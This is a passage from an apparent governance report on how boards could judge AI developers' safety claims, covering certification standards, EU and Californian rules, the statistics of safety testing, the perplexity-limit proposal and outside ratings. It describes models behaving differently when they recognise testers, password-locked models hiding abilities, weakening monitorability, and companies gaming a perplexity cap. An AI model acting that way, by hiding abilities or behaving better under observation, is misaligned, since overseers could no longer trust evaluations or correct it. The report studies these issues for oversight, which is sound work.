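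Outside bodies check the certifiers as well. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from Estonia's standards body EVS, describes ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. National accreditation bodies then assess the certifiers. BSI (2026), the British standards organisation, announced in March that it had become the first certifier with accreditation from the American, British and Dutch bodies. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore already has a complete external yardstick in form, but its criteria set no limit on risk.

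In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had an accredited certificate, which it called independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks (Anthropic, 2025). But a certificate covers only the activities that a company puts forward. In a help article, Anthropic lists this certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface that lets other companies' software use its models. This suggests, but does not prove, that the certificate covers the commercial service and not the training and testing of new models.

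Amazon has been more specific. Its cloud division, AWS, obtained a certificate in November 2024 for four named services, and a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. The four include Textract, which reads scanned documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A clean audit of either does little to address concerns about biological weapons. Google and Microsoft also hold certificates for some of their cloud and office products.

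According to ICAEW's guidance, ISO/IEC 27001, an older standard of the same type for information security, is not suitable criteria for assurance by itself. Someone must first turn it into company-specific objectives. The same is probably true of ISO/IEC 42001. Certification bodies work under their own rules, not ISAE 3000, so the certificates are not improper, but a director should not read one as an assurance opinion.

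### How a certified company could release a dangerous model

Suppose a developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers its model releases. The developer scores every risk from 1 to 5 for both severity and likelihood, then multiplies the two scores. Its policy allows a release if no risk scores above 10 and a senior executive signs off on the remaining risks.

The developer's new model could help someone plan a biological attack that kills thousands of people. The risk team gives this a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 20, which is too high. Engineers add a filter that blocks dangerous questions. The team tests the filter, lowers the likelihood to 2 and records a score of 10. On the company's scale, a likelihood of 2 means a chance of up to 1% a year. The executive signs, and the company releases the model.

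The certification auditor finds everything in order. The company has written criteria for acceptable risk and applied them. It assessed the risk, added and tested a control, and recorded management's approval, and its internal audit team reviewed the file. A good auditor would ask why the likelihood fell from 4 to 2, and might also question whether the company had thought hard enough about the effects on society, since the standard requires an impact assessment. But the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to reject the 1%.

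Other industries have such figures. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that the risk of a single industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year, or 0.02%. The top of the developer's band accepts a risk 50 times as likely, with far more deaths. The company would keep its certificate even though many experts would reject that risk.

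The example generously assumes that the developer's 1% is an honest and competent estimate. In practice nobody knows how to estimate such a probability well, so the company could have written 0.1% or 3% with about as much justification.

### Duties in Europe and California

The European Union and California have made safety frameworks, which were once voluntary, closer to a legal duty. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a provider can sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) to show how it meets them. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and finished it in July 2025.

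The Code's safety and security chapter is the most demanding of the candidates. A signatory must write a safety framework and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. For each severe risk, it must set measurable tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and explain why the risk would be acceptable at a given tier. It must also leave a safety margin and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. METR (2025), a research non-profit that tests AI models, wrote an example framework that follows the Code. It includes the resulting rule that development, release and use go ahead only when the company deems the risk acceptable.

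Under the Code, a company that finds a risk unacceptable has to stop, but the company decides which risks are unacceptable. The Code is still stronger than ISO/IEC 42001 because the company must defend its choice to a regulator that can disagree, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act. If the AI Office rejects a few justifications and explains why, something like a common standard could emerge from its decisions, but it has had only a few months to start. Meta declined to sign the Code, although the Act still applies to it.

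California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses its safeguards, and uses outsiders to check both. The law does not require an outside audit. It defines a catastrophic risk partly by the harm a single incident could cause, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but it does not set a maximum acceptable probability of such harm. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the published framework.

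SB 53 also requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards. These include the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, which both let the company set its own risk limit.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a later version of the sample, draws mainly on the European Code and partly on SB 53. METR wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and warns that it does not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". This warning doesn't prove that compliance is inadequate, because the draft has gaps for companies to fill in and METR cautions that it may not fully comply with the rules. Still, METR has studied these frameworks closely, and it evidently distinguishes a framework that follows the rules from one that makes a model safe enough.

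### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

Businesses that buy AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, also have reasons to want a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched a standard for these customers, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, which *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) lists as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The society controls include safeguards against using the agent for cyberattacks or to harm national security.

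Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 involves testing the product, an AI agent. AIUC sends the agent hostile prompts and checks whether it leaks data, invents facts or uses its tools unsafely. It repeats the technical tests every quarter. A separate audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Sigman says the whole assessment takes four to eight weeks for most organisations.

AIUC has conflicting roles in certification. Sigman says its staff help the client find and fix gaps before AIUC runs the technical tests. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes other conflicts. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. The client chooses its auditor and, because the standard does not define "AI agent", also decides which system to submit. Paperwork alone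 can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, the areas that matter most here.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a fair point about ordinary failures, such as an agent mistakenly refunding a customer, but it is much weaker for catastrophes, where the harm can exceed the policy limit that caps the insurer's loss.

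Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that in October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined AIUC in offering what the two organisations call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common examination in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over matters such as privacy and availability. Desai, whose firm Schellman was the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor and employs Sigman, calls the pairing a promising step.

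SOC 2 has suitable criteria in the accountants' sense, and the AICPA is updating them. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives 15 January 2027 as the end of the comment period. A frontier developer's SOC 2 report is useful evidence about whether outsiders could steal a model, but it doesn't cover what the model could help a user do.

The phrase "business risk" in the announcement matters because, as ICAEW warns, criteria can suit one group of readers and not another. AIUC-1 may serve a company well if it is buying a customer-service agent and wants to know whether the agent will leak data or make things up. But a safety committee needs to know about harm to people who have never dealt with the company.

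The table sets these candidates beside the developers' own safety frameworks.

| Criteria | What they require | Who wrote them | Limit on residual risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nothing, since it is voluntary advice | A US federal agency, after public comment | None; each organisation sets its tolerance | Nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A working system for managing AI risk | International standards committee | None; management approves what remains | Accredited certifiers |
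| EU Code, safety chapter | A framework with measurable tiers, and no release unless the company finds the risk acceptable | Independent experts, for the European Commission | Yes, but the company sets and justifies it | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
| SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows | California's legislature | None | The attorney general |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and technical tests for a chosen agent | AIUC | No overall limit | AIUC, and auditors it accredits |
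| SOC 2 | Controls that meet criteria for security and related matters | AICPA | None | Accounting firms |
| Developers' frameworks | Whatever the developer has promised | The developer | Sometimes, often in general terms | The developer, and outsiders it invites |

### Frameworks that their authors can change

The frameworks that developers write themselves, in the bottom row, matter most in practice. The European and Californian rules both rely on them, and an auditor under the White House Accord will probably have little else that deals directly with severe risk. They are at least relevant, because their thresholds concern the risks a safety committee worries about, which are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

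The frameworks do less well on the other characteristics. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that they share features such as testing schedules and oversight plans, but differ substantially in approach. Nvidia's, for example, emphasizes risks in particular fields of use and does not focus solely on catastrophes. If auditors reported that two signatories of the accord had followed their frameworks, the reports would therefore mean different things. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. It found nothing in xAI's framework that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

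The more serious problem is that the institute may not be neutral. In July 2026 it reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came near specified danger levels. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be careful with the reviewers' opinions and grades. It matters less for the finding that the companies weakened their pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

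Suppose a company's framework in March requires it to pause if a model reaches a certain level. By May, early tests suggest that the next model will reach it. In June the company replaces this requirement with a promise to weigh the risks and benefits, and in July it releases the model. An auditor who checks conformity in December finds no breach, because the company followed the version in force on each date.

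The companies' reasons mostly concern competition. The institute notes that some made their commitments conditional on what rivals do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic argued more broadly, when it replaced its policy with version 3.0 in early 2026, that if a careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It said the result could be a more dangerous world than if the careful developer had kept going. Google DeepMind has likewise argued that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

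This may well be right as an argument about what a company should do. If five developers are a few months apart, a pause by one delays a dangerous capability by a few months at best. But making the promise depend on competitors makes the framework much worse as a set of criteria. To check the promise, an auditor would need to know how dangerous a rival's model is and how good the rival's safeguards are, and most of that evidence is confidential. The condition for relaxing the promise would also hold much of the time, because several developers are so close together. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who served on the institute's panel, described the change more harshly, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

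Companies can have good reasons to revise their frameworks. METR lists plans for periodic updates among the common elements, and a threshold from 2023 could easily be wrong in light of later research. The institute itself credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models in internal use, and it found that five developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks therefore became more complete even as they weakened the promise to stop.

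FASB changes accounting rules for every company at once, whereas each AI developer revises its own safety framework. The European Code and SB 53 require developers to explain their revisions but don't give anyone outside the company a say in them. The Code requires a log of how and why each version changed. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days, so outsiders may learn of the change only after it has taken effect.

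### The case for process standards

Process standards may nevertheless be the right tool while the science is immature. Researchers still dispute what many safety tests measure, and nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, so a numerical limit would be largely guesswork. Once it was in a standard, developers would design their tests around it, and a committee of national delegates might take years to correct it. A requirement to look for risks, test for them and record the results can apply to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It also produces evidence that someone could later use to set a limit.

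Some evidence suggests that such rules can change what companies do. From the late 1980s, more than a dozen US states required factories to write plans for reducing toxic pollution, but generally did not require them to carry the plans out. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories under these rules cut their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere. Managers who have to look for a problem sometimes find one that is cheap to fix. The comparison with AI is limited because developers cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe the way factories can measure their emissions each year.

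This is a good case for requiring developers to have a process, but not for treating conformity with that process as evidence that the risk is acceptable. A developer judges the risk acceptable every time it releases a model, whether or not any standard sets a limit. It can't be confident that its own limit is right if the science is too immature for outsiders to set one.

The accounting rule on loan losses requires banks to disclose and explain an estimate but sets no percentage. A comparable rule for AI could require more than a process without setting a fixed limit. Each developer would state its estimate of the residual risk from each severe danger, the evidence for that estimate, and every threshold it had changed since its last report. An examiner could check this statement for accuracy and bias even if experts disagreed about how much risk was too much. The European Code comes closest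 to such a rule, but the fullest reports go to the AI Office, not the public.

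## Why AI safety measurements are disputed

Any statement of residual risk would rest largely on evaluation results, and experts disagree about how much those results prove. Under the invented virology rule, a model that scores 52% falls below the 60% threshold, so the company releases it with ordinary safeguards. That decision depends on a chain of claims:

1. The model scored 52% on the virology test.
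2. The test measures how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon.
3. The testers got about as much out of the model as a determined user could.
4. Help becomes dangerous only at a score of about 60%.
5. The model will behave in use as it behaved under test.
6. So the risk of releasing it is acceptable.

A director can check the score against the company's records, but the four claims linking the score to the conclusion are assumptions, and a serious mistake in any of them could make the release unsafe.

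### Whether the test measures the danger

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Written virology questions mostly measure knowledge, but growing a virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, so a model's score can overstate or understate how much it would help someone do it. A model could answer nearly every question and still be little use to a beginner whose cell cultures keep dying. A model that does badly on obscure questions could still be very good at working out what went wrong in the laboratory.

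The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, says in its overview *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The most systematic evidence comes from a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from leading research conferences. Many benchmarks had no definition, or a disputed one, of the ability they were meant to measure, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Most of the benchmarks did not concern weapons or cyberattacks, so the review does not prove that safety tests are equally weak, although safety testers use many of the same methods.

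Missing statistics matter when a score is close to a threshold. If a virology test has 100 questions, a score of 52% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points, so the model's performance on all questions of that kind could plausibly be 62%. A company whose threshold lies between those two figures could release a model that exceeds it because of which questions happened to be on the test.

Once every new model scores near the maximum on a test, a committee can also no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, was once a standard measure of progress. The best model scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and that companies have stopped reporting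 results.

### Whether the testers found everything the model can do

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers reword questions, give the model software tools, let it try many times, or train it further on examples of the task. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. Suppose a model produces a working answer to a hard problem only 5% of the time. A tester who asks once will probably record a failure, but a user who asks 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one working answer (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The user still has to recognise the working answer, which is easy when it is a computer program that either runs or doesn't, and much harder when it is a laboratory protocol.

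In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well elicitation can recover a hidden ability. They trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the ability without using it. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. This is encouraging for testers who can retrain the model, but outside testers often cannot. The hiding was also artificial, and an ability that a model had learned to hide in some other way might be harder to recover.

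A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may not have found it in the time they had. Users keep looking for months after the release, with tools that did not exist when the testers finished.

### Where the threshold should be

Even with a perfect measure of a model's abilities, a company would still have to decide how much ability is too much. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as the plans of people who had only the internet. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its framework required stronger safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. A less cautious company could have decided that the same result did not call for them.

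A model's risk depends partly on facts that testing the model can't reveal, such as how many people will try to misuse it. Suppose ten people a year seriously try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.1% a year to about 1%. If only one person tries, it rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Intelligence agencies and criminologists estimate how many people try, but their estimates vary widely. CDT notes that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that there is little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise.

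### What a clean test proves about rare failures

Companies also test whether safeguards hold and whether models behave well. Here the trouble is often that the failures are rare. Suppose testers run a model through 3,000 simulated conversations and it never gives dangerous help. If p is the true chance of a failure in one conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean run of n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

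(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a test finds no failures in n conversations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". For 3,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.1%. A popular chatbot handles ten million conversations in less than a day, and 10,000 of them would fail at that rate.

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But a model that failed once in every 10,000 conversations would still pass this test of 3,000 conversations about three times in four, and it would fail about 1,000 times in ten million conversations. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the testers would need three million conversations without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

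The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often are not. Testers commonly write a few scenarios and have a computer reword them. Suppose the 3,000 conversations are 100 versions each of 30 scenarios. If the model reacts in the same way to every version of a scenario, the testers have really run 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. If the versions are only partly alike, survey statisticians have a rough correction:

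effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 100 and a modest ρ of 0.2, the 3,000 conversations provide about as much information as 144 independent ones. The bound is then about 2%, or 200,000 failures in ten million.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from someone who is trying hard to misuse the model. A random sample of 3,000 will contain about three of these. Three clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, so 6,300 of the 10,000 hostile conversations in ten million could succeed. The overall bound of 0.1% would still be correct, but all the failures would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

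In red-teaming, testers deliberately send far more hostile requests than a random sample would contain. This finds many more problems, but the resulting failure rate covers only the testers' own attacks, and real attackers notice what doesn't work and try something else.

A second safeguard can help a great deal. If a filter and a separate monitor each miss one dangerous request in 1,000 and fail independently, together they miss one in a million. But if both are AI models trained on similar data, they may well miss the same requests.

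### Models that react to the tester

A test can use realistic requests and still be unrepresentative if the model behaves differently for testers. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent non-profit research laboratory, reported evidence of this. Its researchers gave frontier models the same underlying tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

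The effects were small on average, and they don't show that any model was trying to deceive anyone. A model might simply have learned to give specialists the more careful answers they want. The reason hardly matters to a safety committee, because if testers look like specialists to the model, their results may be somewhat better than what the public experiences. A small average can also hide large changes on a few tasks, which might be the dangerous ones.

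Older models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) sometimes showed that the model had recognised the user. Transluce's director told Krywko that such recognition is no longer visible in newer models, and that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample models' behaviour without the models detecting it. Transluce's director objects that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points seem right. Samples from real use would correct for models behaving differently when they detect a test, but a committee deciding whether to release a model doesn't have them yet.

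Companies therefore watch models in use as well. Commonly, one AI model reviews another's actions and reasoning so that it can stop the other before it does harm. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The institute does not sell the models it tests, so its warning deserves more weight than a company's reassurance. A committee that accepts weak test results because it expects a monitor to catch the remaining failures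 should ask how well that monitor works on the newest model.

### The proposal to use perplexity

In late 2026 the two leading developers argued in public about whether a single number could help the industry decide when to slow down. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. They would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

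OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Two days later, UK AISI reported that this ability was eroding.

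Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that the model has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

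N is the number of tokens. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, which is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely options for each token. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the "pretraining loss".

OpenAI published perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures must be logarithms, because perplexity cannot be below 1. If they are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data.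 In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Unlike MMLU, the measure has no ceiling that models have already reached. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A promise to stay above a certain number on this measure also leaves a company less room for interpretation than a promise to write a convincing safety argument.

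### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss curve, and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

One problem with limiting loss is that loss doesn't reflect training done after pretraining. In that later stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, to teach it to solve scientific problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan cited, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

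*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's own data show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate the models. A board committee that had watched only perplexity would have concluded that hardly anything changed between 2023 and late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to work out how much progress a limit would leave untouched. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download, trained to reason at length before answering), released between January 2025 and July 2026. It fitted an equation of this form:

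capability score = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The coefficient c, the improvement over time among models with equal perplexity, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so capability at fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If this holds for the leading developers, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

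Ivanov is not sure that it holds. The leading developers' models are closed, and nobody has observed how companies behave under a cap. Companies would presumably move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning, so the remaining progress could be faster than 52%. Kaplan also objects to this shift, thinking that reinforcement learning is more likely to teach models to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

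### How a company could game the number

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could make its loss look worse, at almost no cost, without making the model any weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a company training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's perplexity would be infinite and would satisfy any limit.

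Anyone would notice that trick, but a company might instead train on data that slightly worsens the score, or change how it splits text into tokens, and it could have legitimate reasons for either. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover any ability the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think auditors might manage this, but they admit that what counts as gaming could be unclear.

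Honest companies could also report figures that can't be compared. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 100, so their losses per token are 1.54 and 2.0, and their perplexities are 4.7 and 7.4. Researchers can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) found that the length of the input and the way testers feed a long text to the model also systematically bias comparisons. A standard would have to specify all of these details.

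The choice of text is also disputed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on catastrophic risk, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact, partly because OpenAI measured the models on code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov found that code, web pages and miscellaneous text gave much the same results for open-weight models, which weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one shared test set for all developers.

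A committee cannot learn from a test set which abilities arrive at which score. Pachocki listed this detachment from practical evaluations among the proposal's weaknesses. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also proves mathematically that a better score need not mean more correct predictions. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times out of ten, but only 0.0001 the tenth time. Its perplexity is about 2.8. A second model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 six times out of ten. The other four times it prefers a wrong token and gives the right one 0.3. Its perplexity is lower, at about 2.2. The second model scores better because it is never badly overconfident, although it is wrong four times as often.

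### Whether a flawed measure is worth having

Most of the critics still want companies to publish perplexity. Larsen and colleagues support the limit even in its current form, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming and tighten the standard in response. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and could then catch up very quickly once it was relaxed or someone broke it. They also think further training alone may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, in which case a limit on perplexity would come too late.

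Kaplan wants to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, alongside loss. These measures would cover much of what loss misses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives figures for the share of AI research that AI performs, the oversight of its agents and the allocation of its computing power. But someone has to decide what counts as a piece of research done by AI, and at present the company does. The broader measures depend more on judgement than perplexity does, which is narrow but fairly exact.

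Both companies would be subject to any limit, so neither is a neutral judge of where it should apply. They agree on much, including that developers should share this kind of data and that loss should not be the only measure. A committee could treat a sudden drop in perplexity as a good reason to test a new model more thoroughly, but it couldn't use perplexity to decide that a model is safe to release. The proposal also leaves out most of what an auditor would need. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

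### The comparison with accounting estimates

Auditors sign company accounts that depend on disputed estimates, such as a bank's expected loan losses, and one could defend AI measurements on the same grounds. This defense is weaker for the most severe risks.

AI developers could build up a record like a bank's history of defaults, but only for common failures. For example, a company could predict that its model will leak private data in one conversation in 100,000, then check a sample of real conversations. It can't check predictions about catastrophes this way because it has no cases to count. Even if developers had released 60 frontier models without a catastrophe, the chance of one per release could still be as high as 5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, by the rule of three), and the next model will be more capable than those 60.

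A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a borrower doesn't become more creditworthy when an auditor opens the file. Managers sometimes make the accounts look better for an auditor, but the auditor can check the cash balance with the company's bank. Nobody outside an AI company holds an independent record of how a new model behaves when it isn't being tested. Logs of real use come closest, but they exist only once the model is in use.

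## Outside ratings of developers' safety frameworks

A committee that cannot interpret test results itself might turn to an existing outside rating of the company as a whole. Several non-profit groups publish grades or scores for AI developers, and one has scored all six signatories of the White House Accord. The ratings are free, and directors can read them without technical training.

### How the raters work

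Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed the first detailed scheme in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research non-profit funded largely by philanthropic grants. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Under the first, credibility, graders judge adequacy, meaning how likely a framework is to keep risks to an acceptable level if the company follows it. The line between B and C is close to a pass mark, because a framework earns a B if the effort behind it appears to match the stakes and a C if the effort falls just short.

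Alaga and colleagues admitted that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that graders might therefore be inconsistent, and that few people could credibly do the grading. They suggested surveying outside researchers, letting graders discuss their reasons and revise their grades, or hiring an auditor with access to confidential information. They published only made-up sample grades, so the rubric is mainly of historical interest.

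SaferAI, a French non-profit, uses a more mechanical method. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, using only the text of each framework. SaferAI had derived the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Two researchers split the initial scoring by criterion, and two others reviewed every score.

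Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. For each of the 780 scores, Stelling and colleagues published the passage they relied on and their reasoning, so a company can dispute the basis for any score.

The criteria cover whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is good. A company with the invented virology rule would get credit for having a threshold whether it was 60% or 95%. Anthropic scored 75% on external audit for promising roughly annual outside reviews, although it limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the accountants' terms, SaferAI's criteria are probably more reliable than those of the 2024 rubric but less relevant to a committee judging adequacy.

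The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. The institute's largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who gave it several hundred million dollars in 2021. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports and benchmark results. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

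Seven outside academics and advocates, all volunteers, then graded the companies. Each reviewer graded the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It keeps the individual grades confidential. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) got a D-, while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and the French company Mistral (0.33) failed.

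### What the choice of domains does to the result

An average of the Index's six domains is broader than a safety committee's question, because the Index covers user privacy, military work and whistleblower protection as well as the management of severe risks. The two domains closest to the committee's question are Risk Assessment, which covers how a company tests its models, and Safety Frameworks. The table gives the letter grades that the Future of Life Institute published for the top three companies, followed by averages calculated from them.

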